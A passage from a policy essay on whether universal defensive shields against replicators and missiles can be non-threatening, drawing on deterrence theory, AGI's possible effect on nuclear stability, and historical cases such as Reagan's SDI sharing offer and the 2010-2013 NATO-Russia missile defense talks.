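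A government also can't bind its successors. Drexler hoped to put shields under institutions with "great built-in inertia regarding their objectives". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) mentions that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might instead help countries make binding commitments. AGI means AI that does most mental work at least as well as the most capable people. A shield that nobody could reprogram would bind every later government. But nobody could correct it if it started destroying the wrong things, so even the government that would own it might hesitate to build it.

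### Invulnerability and hostages

The controller could add a rival's deterrent to the list if the shield is general, but not if it is a machine that can only take apart one kind of replicator. A shield can also weaken a deterrent without acting on it directly.

Jervis warns that a state that becomes invulnerable by being stronger than most others leaves them "few hostages for its good behavior". A state with little to lose from a breakdown of cooperation has little reason to cooperate. Suppose a government would gain 10 points by seizing a disputed island, but has a one-in-five chance of losing 100 points to its rival's retaliation. The expected loss of 20 points exceeds the gain, so the government leaves the island alone. If a shield prevents 95 percent of the damage, the expected loss falls to 1 point and seizing the island becomes worthwhile.

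This reasoning applies to purely local protection too. A vaccine cannot attack anyone, but a state that had both a germ weapon and a vaccine for its own people could use the weapon with less fear. If a government began vaccinating everyone against a disease that no longer occurs in nature, its neighbors would reasonably ask why. The answer would depend on what else the government had, as it did with Egypt's anti-aircraft missiles. Publishing the vaccine's recipe would help because the neighbors could then protect themselves.

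Jervis thinks the safest kind of invulnerability is mostly passive. It lets a state survive if others cheat it, but the state still loses a lot in the long run if cooperation breaks down. Filters and vaccines available to every country come close to this kind of protection. Freitas and Merkle expect that monitoring and prevention modeled on existing defenses against germs would work at least as well against rogue replicators. If so, countries could get much of the protection Drexler wanted without letting anyone's machines patrol the whole world.

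### Could advanced AI give one state such a shield?

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, ask whether AGI will break the nuclear deterrence that has kept the superpowers from war. It might do so, for example, by helping a state build a shield that works. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, list possible "superweapons", including an anti-missile system, which they call defensive, that removes an adversary's ability to strike back. The list also includes sensors that make the ocean "transparent", so that submarines cannot hide, and ways of finding mobile missile launchers.

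Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish between weapons that would give a state wide superiority but leave nuclear deterrence intact and weapons that would give it a "strategic monopoly" and put rivals at its mercy. They do not show how to build the missile shield, but they argue that superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, would speed up all military innovation. If so, one state might learn to find submarines and intercept missiles at about the same time, which would give it both a disarming strike and a shield.

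The political scientist James Fearon argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that AGI will not overturn mutual nuclear vulnerability. According to Rendall and colleagues, he thinks rivals could use countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. The history of missile defense supports him, since decoys and extra warheads have usually been cheaper than interceptors. Other analysts think spies would soon steal whatever gave one side its lead.

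The best reply to Fearon is that AI could advance technology faster than states can adapt their deterrent forces. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that states take a very long time to change these forces. American shipbuilders began the first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and expect to finish it in 2031, and the Navy plans to use the class until late in the century. Some forecasters think AI could bring a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. At that rate, a submarine that took eleven years to build would enter service after 110 years' worth of progress in ways to find it. AI might also speed up shipbuilding, but steel production and shipyard work are harder to accelerate than software development. The paper suggests that constant innovation could probably preserve the ability to retaliate, at the risk of a destabilizing arms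 race.

A shield might be destabilizing even if it doesn't exist. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe how fast, numerous autonomous weapons could knock out nuclear forces and their command systems, and add that the impression that an adversary has such weapons might be enough to undermine deterrence. Rendall and colleagues agree that unjustified fears of a first strike could still make states quick to attack. They also note that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count, so two governments could easily reach different conclusions about who is ahead.

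Sarah Kreps argues in the Perry World House collection that most of the danger comes from the long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives, so reaching it sooner could make the world more stable. Her argument works best if AGI's arrival makes clear what each side can do. If a state secretly used AGI to design a shield, its rivals would be as uncertain as before.

#### Would rivals strike first?

Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to consider sabotage or attacks on data centers before their chance disappears. They recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, traces much of the danger to commitment problems, which Fearon identified in 1995 as a cause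 of war. A state about to become much stronger can promise to be generous later, but nothing will force it to keep its word, so its rival may prefer to fight while it still has a chance. The fourth premise involves the same problem, but here it arises before the shield exists.

These fears depend on what an attack could achieve. Suppose a government sees a 20 percent chance that its rival will build a shield that ends its deterrent, and thinks living under that shield would be half as bad as nuclear war. Waiting is then about as bad as a 10 percent risk of nuclear war. If an attack were certain to stop the project, the government would gain by attacking as long as the attack's risk of causing nuclear war was below 10 percent. If the attack had only an even chance of stopping the project, that risk would have to be below 5 percent.

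*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. It adds that intelligence about the other side's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war, and that there is no obvious threshold for attacking. These points make an early strike on a large, dispersed AI program look like a bad gamble. They apply less to a visible shield in orbit, which would present fewer targets and a clearer deadline for attacking.

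Rendall and colleagues see reasons both to expect and to doubt that a government would risk nuclear war to stop a rival's AI development. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and few would take that risk to stop activity that looks harmless. But the United States took it over missiles in Cuba, and a government might take it again if it saw a rival's AI systems rapidly improving themselves.

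### When rivals might accept a universal shield

Rivals are most likely to accept a shield against a danger that threatens all of them equally. A replicator that could destroy all life would kill its makers too, so few governments would count on one for their security. Machines that could destroy only such replicators would not threaten anything a rival wanted to keep. But states can share a danger and still distrust the equipment built to stop it, as they have with asteroids. And as a shield's list of targets grows, it is more likely to include weapons that some governments value. Nearly everyone would be glad to be rid of runaway replicators, but some governments might want to keep engineered germs, and nuclear powers rely on their missiles.

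Rivals might also accept a shield if they already trusted whoever controlled it. Britain went to great trouble to get its warheads past Moscow's interceptors but has never tried to get past American ones, because it cared more about who owned the interceptors than about the interceptors themselves. However, governments that trust each other this much are hardly rivals, and the trust may not outlast the people in office. Control of the shield could pass to someone else after an ally had given up its own protection.

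A rival might also tolerate a universal shield because it was too weak to object. Gubrud observes that a country completely at the mercy of a stronger power may seek an accommodation, while evenly matched states tend to become more hostile when threatened. If Drexler's leading force had an overwhelming advantage, it might meet little open resistance and mistake this for consent, even though its rivals would still have every reason to look for a way around the shield.

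## Rival shields and ways to make them less threatening

States that could not accept one country's shield might build their own. The Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats* argues that many shields could be safer than one, as long as they monitored each other. The institute, a nonprofit that Drexler co-founded, calls this idea "multipolar active shields".

### Many shields that distrust one another

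Like Drexler, the institute fears that cheap biotechnology and nanotechnology will let a few people kill everyone. Stopping them might take sensors and enforcement machines almost everywhere. The institute opposes giving this job to a world government with a single shield, despite its appeal, because such a government would also consist of people, some of them malicious. Ambitious people would compete harder for its posts as those posts gained power, and decent officials would become targets for extortion. The economist Robin Hanson warns that if a single power ruled the world and destroyed itself, civilization could end with it, whereas other states can replace one that destroys itself. The transition would be dangerous too, since a nuclear state that saw a world government coming might attack first.

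Some of these arguments also apply to national shields, because with five controllers there are five positions that someone could seize. Suppose each controller, whether of a world shield or a national one, has a 1 percent chance per year of turning its shield against others. With five independent national shields, there is nearly a 5 percent chance each year that at least one goes rogue, but only about a 0.1 percent chance that two or more do. If four shields can always stop one rogue, having five is about ten times safer than having a single world shield. If they can't, and one rogue national shield can do as much harm as a rogue world shield, having five is about five times as dangerous.

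The institute therefore wants the shields to be "mutually suspicious", so that no single controller has to be incorruptible. Each shield would watch for dangerous uses of technology and monitor the others. If one went rogue, the rest would combine to shut it down.

To limit spying, sensors would encrypt what they collected, and software would release it only if it matched signs of danger that everyone had agreed on. The institute compares this to a bomb-sniffing dog, which reports explosives and nothing else about a bag's contents. Zero-knowledge proofs, which mathematically prove a statement without revealing anything more, might show that the software had followed its rules. But the institute concedes that while shields can detect when another shield attacks somebody, they cannot detect when it secretly leaks what its sensors have recorded.

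The enforcement machines' designs would be public, and all parties would deploy the machines at the same time after testing them in simulations. Any machine able to kill would carry a recorder, and its footage would become public after a delay, perhaps 20 years at first. The recordings might discourage abuse, but they would be released far too late to help a government decide whether its neighbor's shield had just attacked an innocent country.

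The main problem is that one side might deploy its shield before the others, and the fear of this gives every side a reason to strike first. The institute writes, "We have no simple answer to this problem," and admits to a "great fear" that an active shield would itself amount to a permanent military takeover.

### Three ways shields can interact

Whether several shields can police one another depends on what each can do to the rest.

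| | Ignore one another | Block each other's weapons | Can disable each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Vaccines and air filters | Missile defenses | Machines that can destroy other shields |
| What can the others do about a rogue? | Protect their own people | Stop some of its attacks | Shut it down |
| Does it create a reason to strike first? | Hardly ever | Yes, if the owner can also destroy most of a rival's missiles | Yes, even if nobody has missiles |

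Missile submarines, though not shields, show why making weapons harmless to one another conflicts with using them for policing. These submarines cannot find one another, so they do not threaten each other. For the same reason, if one of ten governments with such submarines went rogue, the other nine could threaten to retaliate but could not use theirs to disarm it. Anti-submarine forces could sink the rogue's submarines, but they could also sink everyone else's, since no design would let them find only the rogue's.

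Shields that only block weapons are no better at policing. If a rogue state launched missiles, its neighbors could shoot some of them down, but its shield would remain intact and protect it from their retaliation. The institute's proposal requires shields that can disable each other, which would make their owners nervous. Jervis argues that the easier a state is to destroy, the more reason it has to attack at the slightest provocation or to join a larger and safer unit.

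### An illustration with five shields

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are five equal shields and that attackers need more than twice the defenders' strength to disable one.

| Attackers | Defenders | Staying out | Attackers' advantage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 to 1 | Attackers win |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 to 1 | Attackers win |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 to 1 | Defenders hold |
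| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 to 1 | Defenders hold |

Four states with shields can stop one rogue state, and three can do it if the fourth stays out. But the same coalition could also defeat a lone state that has done nothing wrong. The institute cites the European balance of power that followed the Peace of Westphalia (1648) as a multipolar order that lasted for centuries. During that time, Russia, Prussia and Austria divided all of Poland among themselves, partly to keep any one of them from gaining more than the others.

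A state that feared Poland's fate would look for an ally. Two allied states with shields are safe from the other three, which is good if both are innocent. If one of them goes rogue and its ally stands by it, nobody can stop it. The institute recommends mutual defense pacts so that the remaining members can restrain one that misbehaves, but a pact could just as easily protect the offender.

The other shields would also have to act fast. Suppose a rogue can disable a single shield by surprise. The three others can still beat it after its first success, but if it disables a second, the remaining two can't. So the survivors have to decide after the first attack whether it was aggression or a justified attack on a rogue, and the attacker will certainly say it was justified.

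Growth creates a similar deadline. If one shield doubles in strength, the other four together have only twice its strength, which is no longer enough to disable it. If it grows any further, it can disable any of them one at a time. The others therefore have a reason to attack while it is still growing, even if it is growing out of fear. If shields could copy themselves as fast as Gubrud's replicators, the others would have no time to ask why one was growing.

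Mistaken accusations would be a problem even if every controller were honest. Suppose one shield in 1,000 goes rogue each year, and each monitor detects 99 percent of rogues but also wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent shields. If one monitor's warning is enough to trigger an attack by the other shields, about 91 percent of their targets will be innocent, because innocent shields are so much more common. If at least three of the four monitors must independently flag a shield, fewer than 1 percent of targets will be innocent. But the institute wants all parties to use the same published design. If they also run the same detection software on the same data, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the share of innocent targets could rise back to about 91 percent. Published designs help rivals check each other's shields, so the parties would have to agree on the rules but write their detection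 software separately.

Changing how much strength attackers need does not remove the conflict between stopping rogues and keeping innocent shields safe. If attackers needed more than four times the defenders' strength, each shield would be safe from the other four, but those four could not stop it if it went rogue. If they needed only a slight advantage, any three shields could overpower the other two. Adding two more equal shields would not remove the conflict either, because five could then stop a pair of rogues but could overpower an innocent pair just as easily.

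### Limits and joint control

If several shields cannot reliably keep one another in check, their owners could still try to make each one less threatening. The main remedies each address a different premise of the argument that rivals could never see a universal shield as purely defensive.

| Remedy | Premise it addresses | How an owner could reverse it | Warning for rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on range, number or site | The shield can act anywhere | Leave the treaty and build more | Months or years for large fixed sites |
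| Joint control | One controller decides what counts as a threat | Take over the control center or build another | Perhaps none |
| Sharing the technology | The controller could cancel its rivals' deterrents and keep its own | Withhold later improvements | A gap that opens gradually |
| Data exchange | Rivals cannot see what the shield is doing | Filter the data or cut the link | Immediate if the link goes dead, none if the data is false |
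| Inspection | Rivals cannot verify the list of threats | Change the software after the inspectors leave | Little, unless the hardware prevents changes |

Limits on shields have the best record, since the ABM Treaty held for thirty years. When the United States left it, Russia had more than two years' warning before the first interceptors went into Alaska. A limit on numbers would also keep any shield in the five-shield example from doubling.

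Limits need revision as technology changes, though. By the 1990s both countries wanted defenses against shorter-range missiles. The treaty restricted only defenses against long-range missiles, but it did not clearly define the difference. The National Academy of Sciences' *Regional Ballistic Missile Defense in the Context of Strategic Stability* (2021) notes that Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin discussed agreements on the dividing line at Helsinki. The agreements drew the line largely by the speed and range of the target missiles used in tests, which the other side could observe. They were signed in 1997 but never took effect.

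Joint control has almost no track record because governments have rejected it before trying it. In December 1985, Reagan's science adviser, Jay Keyworth, suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union jointly control missile defenses in space. An interagency study found serious flaws in the idea. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Poindexter)*, John Poindexter told Reagan that the Soviet Union might secretly sabotage the system or learn enough to develop countermeasures.

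A shared shield also has a logical problem. If both governments must approve each interception, either can veto the other's defense, so the shield will stop only missiles that both want to stop, such as those launched by a third country or by accident. This is useful and leaves both deterrents intact, but it doesn't protect either country from its main rival, which was the reason for wanting a large shield. If either government can fire the interceptors alone, each can use them to block the other's retaliation.

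Reagan returned to the idea early in 1987. The State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting* records that he suggested an international shield that would hit any ballistic missile, with an international group to monitor the American work. Nitze objected that the Soviets would try to control the group by filling it with people they could influence. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger asked whether the United States would go ahead without Soviet agreement, and Reagan said it would. Had the Soviet government heard this exchange, it would have concluded that it could join the project but not stop it.

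### Reagan's offer to share

Reagan's offer to share his missile defense technology more directly addressed the fear that one side would gain an advantage. According to the State Department, under a June 1986 proposal each side would have shared its system after both had witnessed tests, and all responsible nations would eventually have received it.

Reagan repeated the offer to Gorbachev at Reykjavik, Iceland, on October 11, 1986. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* shows that he tied it to a treaty eliminating all ballistic missiles. He argued that without those missiles, neither side could combine a first strike with a shield, and the defenses would protect both sides against cheating and third countries. Gorbachev replied that he could not take the offer seriously. The United States would not give the Soviets oil drilling equipment or even milk factories, he said, and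 sharing advanced technology would be "a second American Revolution". Reagan answered that he would give up the project himself if he thought others would not receive the benefits.

American records suggest that Reagan was sincere but that Gorbachev's doubts were reasonable. In the State Department's *Talking Points Prepared in the National Security Council*, Reagan's staff still included among their tasks finding a way to share the benefits of SDI. Poindexter sent Reagan criteria that required any sharing plan to be consistent with American policy on technology transfer, the kind of policy Gorbachev was complaining about. According to the State Department minutes of the 1987 meeting, Secretary of State George Shultz reminded his colleagues that the offer was to share "the benefits of SDI, not the technology". Weinberger said the idea of sharing had "always scared the pants off some".

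The promise was also a poor signal of American intentions, because it required nothing of the United States until there was a system to share. A greedy government could have made the same promise and broken it later. Gorbachev wanted a restriction that would start at once. At the last session, on October 12, he said he would sign an agreement on deep nuclear cuts if the United States kept its work on space defenses in the laboratory for ten years, and Reagan refused. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) records that Gorbachev objected to outdoor testing because it could lead to a system that would let the United States destroy Soviet nuclear forces. Reagan said there would be no offensive weapons left to destroy by the time anyone could deploy such a system.

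Reagan's reply was sound if both countries eliminated their missiles. If they kept some, the value of sharing would depend on what the shields protected. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles with one warhead each and 500 interceptors that work 70 percent of the time. Suppose also that a warhead that reaches a silo has a 90 percent chance of destroying the missile inside. If the interceptors protect only cities, a first strike leaves the victim with 100 missiles, and fewer than one of their warheads should get through the attacker's shield. Sharing would then give both sides a reason to strike first, when before only the side with the shield had one.

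If the interceptors also protect silos, they stop about 350 of the attacking warheads. The victim keeps about 415 missiles, and about 107 of their warheads get through. In this case sharing makes a first strike much less attractive. But the result assumes the attacker cannot disable the victim's shield first, so this benefit would be lost if each side's shield could disable the other's.

Governments may find it easier to share technology that only restrains its user. The Foresight Institute says the United States unconditionally offered other nuclear powers its inventions for preventing unauthorized launches. These devices did not help recipients attack or block retaliation, and every country was safer if nobody launched by mistake. States with active shields could also share locks and safety tests unconditionally, even if they kept the rest of the shields' technology secret.

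### The NATO-Russia talks, 2010 to 2013

The most serious attempt to make a missile defense less threatening through cooperation began at NATO's Lisbon summit in November 2010. NATO decided to protect all its European territory, and Russia's president, Dmitry Medvedev, proposed a common European system with shared command, which he called "sectoral". The Russian military expert Alexander Golts told The Moscow Times (2011) that Russia would stop missiles crossing its territory toward Europe, while NATO would stop those crossing NATO territory toward Russia.

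A Russian diplomat said this division would assure Moscow that the European shield would not weaken its nuclear forces, according to the International Relations and Security Network. NATO would have had little need for interceptors able to reach missiles over Russia. But Estonia or Poland would have had to rely on Russia to stop some of the missiles aimed at them, and Russia could have let those missiles pass in a crisis. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2012), NATO's Secretary General, Anders Fogh Rasmussen, rejected the plan in June 2011, saying the alliance could not "outsource" its defense obligations to non-members.

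NATO proposed two separate missile defense systems, one Russian and one its own, linked by two joint centers. In the first center, each side would supply radar and satellite data after removing anything sensitive, and staff would combine the data into a single picture. According to the European Leadership Network's *Missile Defense How to Overcome the Obstacles to RF US NATO Cooperation*, this picture would go to NATO's and Russia's separate command centers. In the second center, officers would plan how to coordinate Russian and NATO decisions to fire. Brookings' *Russia Can Be a NATO Ally* called it a "frustrating irony" that the two sides largely agreed on these practical arrangements.

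The United States and Russia disagreed about the shield's future capabilities. The United States planned to deploy hundreds of increasingly capable interceptors by 2020, according to the Arms Control Association's *Missile Defense Cooperation Stalls*, and Russia wanted assurances that they would not be aimed at its missiles. NATO offered transparency and a close look at the shield's technical capabilities, but The Moscow Times' *NATO Hopes to Link Russia to Missile Shield* reports that the Kremlin kept pressing for legal guarantees. A Moscow research institute concluded in 2012 that the United States had no defense able to stop Russian retaliation and would not have one in the foreseeable future, so better data about the existing shield could do little to settle the dispute.

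A legal guarantee might have bound future American governments more firmly, but Russia had already seen the United States leave the ABM Treaty. In 2013, according to press reports cited by the National Academy of Sciences, President Obama offered a legally binding agreement on transparency. That June, Putin agreed in general that both sides should be more open. In October he dissolved the Russian government's working group on missile defense cooperation with NATO, and American and Russian officials last met on the subject in December. Three months later Russia annexed Crimea, and the Pentagon suspended all military contacts with Russia.

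Earlier cooperation had ended in much the same way. NATO and Russia held four joint missile defense exercises between 2004 and 2008, then suspended the program after Russia's war with Georgia. Data exchange thus broke down twice when relations did, even though each side most needs information about the other's shield in a crisis. Ifri's *Deja Vu with BMD* (2013) argues that the repeated collapse of talks also caused frustration that deepened the distrust between the two sides.

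### Inspecting the machines and the rules

In October 2007, according to the National Academy of Sciences, the United States offered Russia data, technical monitoring of the interceptor and radar sites then planned for Poland and the Czech Republic,
 places for Russian liaison officers at American sites, and a promise to discuss any major changes first. In April 2008 Russia still opposed the planned sites, but said the measures would help ease its concerns if the two countries agreed on them and carried them out. The Obama administration canceled the sites in 2009, so the monitoring was never tested.

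This kind of inspection could settle some disputes about hardware. Russian officers inside the Romanian site, for example, could have checked whether its launchers were equipped to fire cruise missiles, though they would have had to keep checking.

The rules that determine what a shield attacks are harder to inspect. An owner could publish the shield's software and let rivals test it on simulated threats, but they would also need to know that the shield was running that version. The Foresight Institute describes a discouraging precedent from American surveillance. William Binney, an NSA official, worked on ThinThread, a prototype that kept data about individuals encrypted unless a judge found probable cause. The agency canceled it and eventually used a system without those protections. A government that can build a system with such protections can usually build one without them, and may prefer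 to.

Even a rule that nobody can change relies on sensors, and someone could feed them false evidence. Sensors can also fail, as in 1983, when Soviet satellites gave a false warning of five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. An automatic shield might have done little harm by firing interceptors at those imaginary missiles, but it could have started a war if it had responded by disabling another country's shield.

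Shields might be less threatening if each acted automatically but its hardware required several states to approve any change to its list of threats. No single government could then add a rival's submarines. The states would still have to decide how many approvals to require. Suppose each of five states has an independent 90 percent chance of approving an update needed against a new weapon. If all five must agree, the update has only a 59 percent chance of passing. If four are enough, the chance rises to 92 percent, but four states can then add the fifth state's deterrent to the list.
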